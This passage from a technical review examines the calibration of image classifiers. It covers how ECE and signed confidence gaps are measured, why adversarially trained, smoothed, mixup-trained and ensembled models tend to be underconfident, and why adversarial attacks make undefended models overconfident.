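3. For each prediction in the part set aside, see whether the recalibrator lowers or raises the confidence. If it lowers it, add the confidence minus the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) to the overconfidence total. If it raises it, add the outcome minus the confidence to the underconfidence total.
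4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average.

In the example above, a good recalibrator would raise the 0.60s and lower the 0.95s, and the procedure would give about 0.10 for each type of error.

Only the direction of the recalibrator's correction matters here, not its size. When the direction is wrong, the prediction adds a negative amount on average, so V-ECE tends to be slightly too low. Wrong directions are most likely when c and q are close, and in those cases they have little effect on V-ECE.

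Berta and colleagues tested the split between overconfidence and underconfidence on synthetic two-class data with known frequencies. They measured no underconfidence in a purely overconfident model, no overconfidence in a purely underconfident one, and equal amounts of each in a model built to have both. They also tested the total error on predictions from real classifiers, but demonstrated the split only on the synthetic data. With more than two classes, the split covers only the predicted class.

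### Confidence on errors and doubt on correct answers

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) reports a different pair of numbers, following a 2015 definition. Overconfidence o is the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence u is the mean doubt (one minus the confidence) on correct ones. Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence the same way.

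Neither o nor u alone shows the direction of miscalibration. A model that always reports 0.90 but is right only 75% of the time scores o = 0.90 and u = 0.10. Wenger and colleagues note that this definition counts such a model as partly underconfident, although its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Weighting the two numbers by accuracy recovers the signed gap. With accuracy a, a share 1 − a of the predictions is wrong and has mean confidence o, and a share a is right and has mean confidence 1 − u. The overall mean confidence is therefore

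$$(1-a)\,o + a\,(1-u) = a + (1-a)\,o - a\,u$$

Subtracting a from both sides gives

$$\text{mean confidence} - a = (1-a)\,o - a\,u$$

For the model that reports 0.90, this difference is 0.25 × 0.90 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15, which equals its confidence minus its accuracy (0.90 − 0.75). For a calibrated model, the difference is zero. Wenger and colleagues prove that its absolute value can't exceed the calibration error.

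The formula helps in reading published results. If a defended model is right 90% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.60 on its mistakes and 0.85 on its correct answers, its signed gap is 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.90 × 0.15 = −0.075. The model is therefore underconfident on average, even though the 0.60 may look like overconfidence.

### How large each error can be

Accuracy limits how far a model can err in each direction. Call a model purely overconfident if its confidence is never below the share of correct predictions at any level. Its ECE equals its signed gap, and since mean confidence can't exceed 1,

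$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - a \le 1 - a$$

For a purely underconfident model the signs are reversed. Softmax with K classes never gives a confidence below 1/K, so

$$\text{ECE} = a - \text{mean confidence} \le a - \frac{1}{K}$$

Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, prove the overconfident limit, and a looser underconfident limit of a, for models that err in one direction almost always. Subtracting 1/K tightens the second limit. With ten classes, the limits are:

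| Accuracy | Largest ECE if purely overconfident | Largest ECE if purely underconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.95 | impossible |

At 5% accuracy, the mean confidence is at least 0.10, so the model must be overconfident on average, though it could still be underconfident on a few inputs. An attack that lowers accuracy therefore raises the largest possible average overconfidence and reduces the largest possible average underconfidence.

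A similar limit applies to models that err in both directions. In any overconfident bin, the gap is at most the share of predictions in that bin that are wrong, so across all bins, overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the model's overall error rate. The invented defended model in the first section had 87% accuracy on clean inputs and an ECE of 0.21. Even without knowing its mean confidence, a reader can work out that overconfidence accounts for at most 0.13 of that ECE and underconfidence for at least 0.08.

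The limits also make it risky to compare ECEs across models with different accuracies. An ECE of 0.04 is close to the worst possible for an overconfident model that is 95% accurate, but very good for one that is 55% accurate. Panchenko and colleagues observe that high accuracy is usually enough to keep an overconfident network's ECE low. A low ECE from a very accurate network is therefore weak evidence that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

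### The hard–easy effect

With two classes, the overconfident and underconfident limits are equal at 75% accuracy. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people answering two-choice general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Later researchers called this the hard–easy effect, and many explained it as a bias in how people weigh evidence.

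Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, replied that much of it is an artefact of scale and method. They gave several reasons:

- The confidence scale for a two-choice question runs from 0.5 to 1. On a set where everyone is right, people can only be underconfident, and on a set where they are right half the time, they can only be overconfident. Random error in how people use the scale can then produce the effect without any bias in judgement.
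- The signed gap contains accuracy with a minus sign. If a group's true accuracy and confidence are both 0.75, but by luck it scores 0.70 on the test, it appears both less able and overconfident by 0.05. A lucky group appears more able and underconfident.
- Confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated, so groups with very low accuracy tend to have confidence closer to the average.

Juslin and colleagues also argued that researchers had picked too many trick questions. They reviewed 130 sets of results and compared question samples drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all the countries of the world, with samples that experimenters had chosen in other ways. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both, but people got 72% right on the random samples and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 0.01 and 0.09 respectively. When they compared hard samples with 65% correct in each, overconfidence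 was still lower on the random samples (0.05) than on the others (0.10).

They then corrected 17 of their own data sets for the limits of the scale and for the shared error in accuracy. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect could be zero. The correction covers only data from their own laboratory, but it shows how much of the pattern measurement alone can produce. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived mathematically that judges of every type show the effect under almost all realistic conditions. If so, finding the effect in a particular judge reveals little about how that judge thinks.

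Language models show the effect too. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the correct age. The researchers could compute the true probability from US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Mean stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
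| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Because the true probabilities came from life tables, luck in a test sample can't explain the result, which removes one of Juslin and colleagues' objections. The scale is still bounded, and most of the models rounded their confidence to multiples of 5%. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does. The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models, whose overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points for each 10-point increase in difficulty, compared with 7.3 points for the six chat models.

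Whatever the psychological explanation, a classifier's signed gap describes its performance on a particular set of inputs, and the sign can change on a harder set. For example, a model whose mean confidence stays at 0.70 is underconfident on a test set where it gets 87% right and overconfident on one where it gets 53% right.

### How well a test set can measure the error

These calculations all use the accuracy observed on a test set, which differs from the true accuracy by chance. This random error biases ECE upward because ECE uses absolute values, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions with confidence close to 0.80, and an evaluator divides them into bins of equal size. The average ECE should be zero but comes out as follows.

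| Predictions | Bins | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but overconfident and underconfident predictions then cancel more within each bin, which makes the ECE too low. Wenger and colleagues found that 15 bins, a common choice, underestimated the error for some of their networks because most confidences fell into one or two bins. They used 100 bins instead, which is reasonable only with a large test set. Nixon and colleagues recommend adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of predictions and are therefore narrower where many predictions have similar confidences.

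The signed gap uses no bins and has no such bias. With 1,000 predictions at 80% accuracy, its standard error is about 0.013, so a measured gap of −0.05 is very unlikely to be due to chance. A test set can therefore be large enough to show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but too small to measure its ECE well.

Berta and colleagues measured the bias on realistic data. They took the predictions of 176 two-class models, used a separate model to learn how often the outcome occurred at each predicted probability, and drew new labels from those frequencies, so they knew the true calibration error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high on 88% of the simulated test sets. Its median estimate was 1.33 times the true value, compared with 0.84 times for V-ECE. Most of these models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and chance matters most when the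 true error is that small.

The choice of metric can also change which model looks best. Nixon and colleagues corrected an ImageNet network's confidences by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy found in its bin on separate data. They did this once with all classes pooled and once class by class, then scored both versions with ordinary ECE and with a variant that measures each class's probabilities separately.

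| Metric | Uncorrected | Pooled correction | Class-by-class correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-by-class ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

The class-by-class correction does worse than no correction on ordinary ECE, but it is the best of the three on the other metric. Each correction does best on the metric that resembles it. Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten models per data set under many versions of calibration error. The average correlation between rankings ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of metric, and from 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

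A biased metric can still rank models well if it overestimates all of them by a similar amount. In Berta and colleagues' two-class tests, some estimators that usually overstated the error put models in the right order more often than V-ECE did, although V-ECE gave the best rankings with more than two classes. This depends on scoring every model with the same method on the same data, so a paper can't assume its ranking is right if it compares its own ECE with figures copied from other papers that used different bins or test sets.

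## Why cautious models score badly on clean inputs

Defended classifiers are usually underconfident on clean inputs, although ordinary training tends to make classifiers overconfident. Bai and colleagues give the example of an overconfident CIFAR-100 network with a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, a signed gap of +0.15. They showed that overconfidence also appears in a model far too small to memorise its training examples, although it is commonly explained by large networks having enough parameters to do so.

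### Overconfidence from ordinary training

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and outputs a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Even when the data really come from such a model with d weights, and the number of training examples, n, is much larger than d, the fitted model is provably overconfident at every predicted probability above 0.5. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so training on ten times as many examples reduces it to about a tenth.

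The cause is that weights fitted to a finite sample are slightly wrong. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to every input with a fitted score of 2.2. The true scores of these inputs are closer to zero on average, for example 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. They also vary from input to input. If half of them are 1 and half are 3, the true probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, which average only 0.84. The logistic curve flattens as the score rises, so the inputs with low true scores lose more probability than the others gain.

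The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights, though such a penalty would generally reduce the error. It also assumes that n and d grow together. If d stays fixed while n grows, standard theory predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. But simulations with only 100 weights closely matched the proof's predictions, and logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes was also overconfident. Bai and colleagues constructed an underconfident model of this kind by replacing the logistic curve with one of a different shape, but in simulation the underconfidence appeared only at predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

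In neural networks, this overconfidence is worst on the inputs that are easiest to attack. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) took ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and searched for the smallest change to each test image that would flip the predicted class. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and measured calibration on the unaltered images.

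Mean confidence was above accuracy in every group. The ECE was close to zero for the images hardest to attack and generally grew as images became easier to attack. Easily attacked images lie near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, so its confidence should be lower for them. Confidence did fall for these images, but accuracy fell further. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

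Lowering confidence near the boundary should therefore help an ordinary network. Adversarial training lowers confidence much more widely, including on images that the network nearly always classifies correctly.

### How adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda and colleagues offer a derivation for two classes, A and B. Suppose an image is ambiguous, so that its label is A with probability z and B otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of α. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the two labels:

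$$-z \ln \alpha - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

This is lowest when α equals z, so with unlimited data an ordinary model would be calibrated.

In adversarial training, the attacker knows the label and lowers the probability of whichever class is correct. If each attack lowers it by β, the average loss becomes

$$-z \ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to α is zero, which requires

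$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Solving for α gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best stated probability is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. The model still predicts A and is right 90% of the time on the clean image, so its signed gap is 0.74 − 0.9 = −0.16. Its Brier score on the clean image is 0.026 worse than a calibrated model's, and its log loss is 0.081 worse.

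The model is underconfident in A because of the rarer label, B. If it gave A a probability close to 0.80, an attack on the images labelled B could push the probability of B almost to zero, where log loss is very large. Keeping some probability on B limits that loss but lowers confidence on clean images.

The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, in which changing the parameters to fix one weakness would create another. It also treats β as a fixed number, and the result depends heavily on this. If the attack instead always shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.69, the same minimisation gives 0.94 for z = 0.9, which is overconfident. A fixed shift in the logits changes a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1, so greater confidence gives some protection. In a real network, the strength of the attack depends on the parameters being trained, so neither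 version is exact.

Another weakness of the argument is that it applies only when labels are ambiguous. If an image's label is always A, the attacker only lowers the probability of A, and the model gains nothing by keeping probability on B. The best undefended models classify almost every CIFAR-10 image correctly, so few of those images can be very ambiguous. Ledda and colleagues present the theory as a guide for research and say it may not match real conditions. Their measurements are better evidence than the theory that defended models are underconfident.

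### Signed gaps of 23 defended models

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 8,000 test images from each data set. They also ran two attacks on confidence, using 150 steps of projected gradient descent and the usual limits. The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the class the model already predicts, so the predicted class stays the same. The underconfidence attack pushes all the class probabilities towards equality. It is meant to change only the confidence, but its formula doesn't prevent the predicted class from changing too.

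Ledda and colleagues report underconfidence as positive in their tables, although their formula would make it negative. The table below reverses their signs, so negative numbers mean underconfidence. Ledda and colleagues used the midpoint of each confidence bin instead of its mean confidence, so the figures approximate the signed gap.

| Inputs | Underconfident models | Average signed gap | Range |
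|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 14 of 15 | −0.19 | −0.39 to +0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, underconfidence attack | 14 of 15 | −0.28 | −0.44 to +0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, overconfidence attack | 9 of 15 | −0.09 | −0.29 to +0.06 |
| ImageNet, clean | 7 of 8 | −0.12 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| ImageNet, underconfidence attack | 8 of 8 | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.11 |
| ImageNet, overconfidence attack | 4 of 8 | +0.08 | −0.07 to +0.28 |

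The most cautious CIFAR-10 model classifies about 86% of clean images correctly, and its signed gap of −0.39 implies a mean confidence of about 47%. Reviewing every prediction with confidence below 50% would therefore mean checking many correct answers.

Robustness doesn't require this much caution. Four of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 66% and 68%, but their signed gaps on clean inputs are −0.09, −0.19, −0.29 and −0.32. The least cautious model's clean accuracy is about 3.5 points lower than that of the other three. The models differ in training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show why some are more cautious.

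Only one CIFAR-10 model, at +0.01, isn't underconfident. It is 93.7% accurate on clean images and almost calibrated on average. Its design interferes with gradient-based attacks, and Ledda and colleagues mark its attack results as unreliable, but this doesn't affect its results on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, the overconfidence attack brought the average signed gap closer to zero, from −0.19 to −0.09. Most of these models looked better calibrated after the attack because they had been too cautious on clean inputs. The four older ImageNet models started closer to zero, with clean gaps between −0.11 and +0.01, and the attack made them overconfident, with gaps between +0.12 and +0.28.

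All 23 models are defended, so these figures alone can't show that the defence caused the underconfidence. Comparing defended networks with undefended counterparts, as Grabinski and colleagues did for 71 pairs, provides better evidence.

### Softened labels and mixed images

Label smoothing can also make a model cautious, without any adversarial training. Ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a small share of the correct class's probability, often written ε, and divides it equally among all the classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. A network that reproduced these targets would be underconfident on any group of inputs where it was right more than 91% of the time.

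Ao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without label smoothing on Tiny-ImageNet. The ECE fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.1%, but the network went from overconfident to underconfident by their combined class score. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, had almost the same result. Both methods replaced one error with another, although the ECEs alone would suggest a small improvement. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the ECE from 6.5% to 2.8% and left the network overconfident, so the amount of smoothing that corrects one network can be too much for another.

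Qin and colleagues adjust the amount of label smoothing during training. They group the training images by how easily an attack succeeds, and give each group its own target for the correct class. After each pass through the data, they measure confidence minus accuracy on a matching group of validation images. They lower the target if the network is overconfident, which adds smoothing, and raise it again if the network has become too cautious, which removes smoothing.

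Mixup blends pairs of training images along with their labels. An image made from 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The network learns to give intermediate probabilities to blended images, but the test images aren't blended. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that this difference between training and test images can leave the network underconfident.

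Their results with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images show why people use mixup anyway. A single network trained without it had an accuracy of 63.7% and an ECE of 20.7%, mostly from overconfidence. With mixup, accuracy rose to 66.5% and the ECE fell to 7.0%. When they averaged the predictions of 30 networks trained with mixup, accuracy rose to 70.7%, but the ECE nearly doubled to 13.9% because the average was underconfident.

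### Why averaging models makes them cautious

An ensemble averages the probabilities of separately trained models, called members. This averaging can make the ensemble underconfident even when every member is calibrated.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. Each classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those. Their agreement is extra evidence, but the average probability stays at 0.80. They disagree on the other 32%, where the average is 0.50 for each class and the ensemble is right half the time. Overall, the ensemble's accuracy is 0.80 and its mean confidence is 0.70, so it is underconfident by 0.10.

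Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version for two classes. They define a score D that is the Brier score minus the Brier score expected if the model's probabilities were true. It is zero for a calibrated model, and lower values mean less confidence relative to the model's accuracy. For K members with average prediction $\bar{p}$,

$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} D(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

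The last term is the average squared disagreement between members. It is never negative, so averaging can only lower D, and lowers it more when the members disagree more. This helps if the members are overconfident, which explains why many early studies found that ensembles improved calibration. If the members are already calibrated, any disagreement makes the ensemble underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery found both outcomes in an experiment on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup. They averaged a set of overconfident networks, then calibrated each network separately and averaged them again.

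| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of original members | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Calibrated members | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of calibrated members | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |

Averaging the calibrated members made the ECE about six times worse but improved both the log loss and the Brier score. Those two scores also depend on accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points. A cautious ensemble can therefore have a much worse ECE than its members and still give better probabilities overall. The caution still does some harm, since averaging the original, overconfident members gives the same accuracy and better scores on all three measures.

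Averaging models and training them with mixup are both sources of underconfidence, and combining them adds the two effects together. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) illustrates this with an ensemble of four small networks trained on five clusters of artificial data. Without mixup, the ensemble was extremely confident everywhere except at the boundaries between classes. With mixup, it was confident only in small areas around the training clusters. Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem with two other methods of averaging models trained with mixup. In all four of their comparisons, averaging raised the ECE above that of the single models, in the worst case from 4.9% to 9.1%.

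### Undefended ImageNet models

By 2023, many widely used image classifiers were underconfident even without any defence. Before any correction, the nine ImageNet models that Ao and colleagues classed as underconfident had an average ECE of 8.1%, compared with 3.1% for the four overconfident ones. The overconfident group included three older convolutional networks and the original vision transformer.

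For some models, Ao and colleagues also published the average gap among underconfident classes, the average gap among overconfident classes, and the share of classes in each group. ImageNet's test classes are equal in size, so weighting each average gap by its group's share of the classes gives a close estimate of the plain signed gap.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
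| ViT (original vision transformer) | 83.3% | 0.022 | +0.018 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 81.3% | 0.064 | −0.064 |
| Swin (transformer) | 84.4% | 0.087 | −0.086 |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 79.3% | 0.174 | −0.164 |

For the last three models, the signed gap is nearly as large as the ECE, so almost all of the calibration error is underconfidence. ConvMixer and EfficientNet, both convolutional, have the two largest ECEs among the 13 models, so a transformer architecture isn't the common factor.

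*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Someone choosing between these two by ECE alone would pick the less accurate model.

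Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on photographs altered by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Every model's accuracy fell as the alterations became stronger. The older models' ECE rose, but the recent models' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, where the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

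Nobody has separated the causes of this underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues list several possible causes, including network design, the amount and variety of training data, and training methods such as augmentation. Some of their evidence suggests that training matters more than design. When they adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to medical images, the models returned to the usual pattern of higher calibration error where they made more mistakes. The ConvNeXt that Ao and colleagues tested also had an ECE of only 0.036, less than half that of the more heavily pretrained version in the 2025 study. A designer therefore can't assume that a certain type of model will be cautious, and has to measure the particular trained version on the intended kind of input.

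### Models that combine images and language

Underconfidence can also come from how a program turns scores into probabilities. CLIP and SigLIP classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities, and therefore severe underconfidence. CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, even a score of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others gives a softmax confidence of only 0.007. Even an accurate model therefore needs its scores multiplied by a large number before softmax can give a high confidence.

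Models that give written answers to questions about images can be underconfident or overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence of two such models from the probabilities they gave to the words of their short answers. SmolVLM2-500M, a small model, was right on 92.2% of questions about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.078 of its ECE of 0.431, so underconfidence accounts for at least 0.353. On another set of questions, the same model was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.228. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave every answer a confidence of about 0.999, so nobody could use its confidence to find its mistakes.

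Most of the evidence on language models still points to overconfidence. Ao and colleagues describe most of their BERT-type text classifiers as underconfident, but their table shows that seven of the eight were overconfident before correction. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked models that handle images and text to state their confidence in words. Most were overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task.

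## Why overconfidence dominates under attack

An attack that changes the predicted class usually makes a classifier overconfident, because it lowers accuracy much more than it lowers confidence. Suppose an undefended model has 95% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.95 on clean inputs. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 5% but its mean confidence stays at 0.95, so its signed gap goes from 0 to +0.90. Its Brier score rises from 0.05 to 0.86, and its log loss from 0.20 to 2.85.

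The change in the signed gap depends only on the two drops:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{attacked}} = \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} + (\text{drop in accuracy} - \text{drop in confidence})$$

Whenever accuracy falls further than confidence, the gap moves towards overconfidence. A model that starts with a gap of −0.20 becomes overconfident only if accuracy falls more than 20 points further than confidence.

### Why confidence recovers after the class changes

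An attacked input has to cross a decision boundary, where confidence is low, before the predicted class changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) often moves the input well past the boundary. The invented logits below show the effect for three classes, with the true class listed first.

| Stage | Logits | Predicted class | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 5, 1, 0 | true class | 0.98 | 0.02 |
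| At the boundary | 3, 3, 0 | tie | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| After more steps | 1, 5, 0 | wrong class | 0.98 | 4.02 |

At the decision boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. PGD continues past the boundary because the loss keeps growing as the true class's probability falls. With two classes, all the probability removed from the true class goes to the wrong one, so raising the loss also raises confidence in the wrong answer. With more classes, that probability could spread over several wrong answers, so high confidence is likely but not guaranteed.

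An attack that removes nearly all of a model's accuracy makes it overconfident, even when the attack also halves its confidence. Confidence ends up lower when an attack stops as soon as the class changes. Grabinski and colleagues describe Square Attack as one that alters the image at random, within the limit, until the label flips. If such an attack succeeded on every image and left a mean confidence of 0.45, accuracy would be zero and the signed gap would still be +0.45.

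Adversarial training reduces how far an attacker can move the logits. If a defended model's logits are 2, 1 and 0, its confidence is 0.67. An attacker who can shift them only to 1.4, 1.6 and 0 still changes the predicted class, but the model's confidence in the wrong answer is 0.49.

### Calibration error when almost every prediction is wrong

If a model gets almost every input wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to its mean confidence, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the accuracy is near zero.

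A useless model can have a fairly low ECE. A ten-class model that is always wrong with a confidence of 0.15 has an ECE of 0.15, which is lower than many defended models have on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50% and not meaningful when nearly all predictions are wrong. The second claim goes a little too far, since ECE still measures how overconfident the model is. But it doesn't measure whether the few correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong ones, and it should be reported with accuracy.

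### Defended models and their undefended counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues tested 71 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. They compared each one with a model of the same architecture trained without any defence, and recorded the confidence of both on clean images and under two attacks, PGD and Square Attack.

The paired models differ in more than the defence. Some defended models used extra training data, but none of the undefended CIFAR models did. The undefended models' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images ranged from 76% to 96%, and some were less accurate than their defended counterparts. In one pair, the defended model reached 92.2% and the undefended model 87.9%.

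On clean images, most undefended models were very confident in both correct and wrong predictions. Under PGD they were more confident when wrong than when right. The defended models were less confident overall, and on average they remained less confident when wrong than when right.

Two CIFAR-10 architectures had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, so this seems to come from their design. One normalises its internal features and the weights of its last layer, and the other combines three pretrained networks. They were still not well calibrated, because they were underconfident in their correct predictions and comparatively confident in their wrong ones.

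Grabinski and colleagues also report the average ECE of each group.

| Models | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 for undefended CIFAR-10 models on clean images can't be the ECE of accurate, overconfident models. Their accuracy averages about 92% over the 49 pairs, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of the ECE, and underconfidence would have to account for at least 0.59. Their mean confidence would then be at most about 0.40, but the same paper describes them as highly confident in all their predictions. Croce and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.04 for an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

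The paper doesn't explain the figure. It may be the mean confidence on wrong predictions, which Grabinski and colleagues call overconfidence and for which 0.67 would be plausible. Their earlier workshop version has a chart labelled "overconfidence" with the same axis ranges as the later chart of ECE, which weakly suggests a labelling error but doesn't confirm one. The clean CIFAR-100 figure of 0.31 is also slightly too high to come from overconfidence alone, which could contribute at most 0.27 at those models' average accuracy.

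The CIFAR-100 results under PGD don't favour the defended models either, although the table's caption describes their ECE as significantly lower on all samples. The average ECE is 0.22 without a defence and 0.23 with one. The undefended models were right on only about 10% of the attacked images, so an ECE of 0.22 implies a mean confidence of at most about 0.32. Their ECE was low for such inaccurate models because their confidence was low too. The study is better evidence that defended models are less confident in their mistakes than it is for any particular difference in ECE.

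### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

A threshold for human review is useful only if correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

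Grabinski and colleagues give the AUC for six CIFAR-10 models of two architectures.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, undefended | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, defended | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PreActResNet-18, defended, new downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, defended | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
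| WideResNet-28-10, defended, learned activation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

PGD almost reverses the undefended PreActResNet-18's confidence ranking, so that wrong predictions mostly rank above correct ones. This fits how the attack works. A successful attack can push the image far past the decision boundary and raise confidence in the wrong class, while a failed attack still lowers the probability of the correct class. A user who sent low-confidence predictions for review would check most of the few correct answers and accept the wrong ones.

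Confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones slightly less well in the defended models than in the undefended ones on clean images, but much better under PGD. The defended models' wrong answers under attack have low confidence, so a confidence threshold can catch many of them. Their confidence also helps to distinguish correct predictions on clean images from wrong ones on PGD-attacked images, so it can serve as a rough attack detector, whereas the undefended models' confidence fails completely at this.

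Two of the defended models in the table have a modified network. One uses a downsampling step that Grabinski and colleagues designed to avoid distortion when the network shrinks its internal images. The other learns the shape of its activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input. Both have slightly higher AUCs than the standard defended models, but there is little evidence for the learned activation function because only one leaderboard model had one.

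Square Attack gave a less clear result. The undefended CIFAR-10 models kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under it, often matching or beating the defended ones. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that defended models overfit the kind of attack they trained on. But the CIFAR-10 attack may have been weak, since the paper lists the undefended models' robust accuracy as 0%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the defended models did much better under Square Attack.

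| ImageNet models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0% | 11% |
| Five defended models | 53% to 68% | 29% to 45% | 42% to 61% |

The defended CIFAR-10 models were also less overconfident than their counterparts on unattacked images degraded by noise, blur or weather effects. Their confidence was a poorer guide to correctness when the degradation changed the colours of the whole image, as with fog or changes in brightness, contrast and saturation.

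### When a cautious model looks better under attack

A defended model that is underconfident on clean inputs can become better calibrated under attack, as the recent ImageNet models in Hekler and colleagues' study did on degraded photographs. The invented figures below show one model under two attacks.

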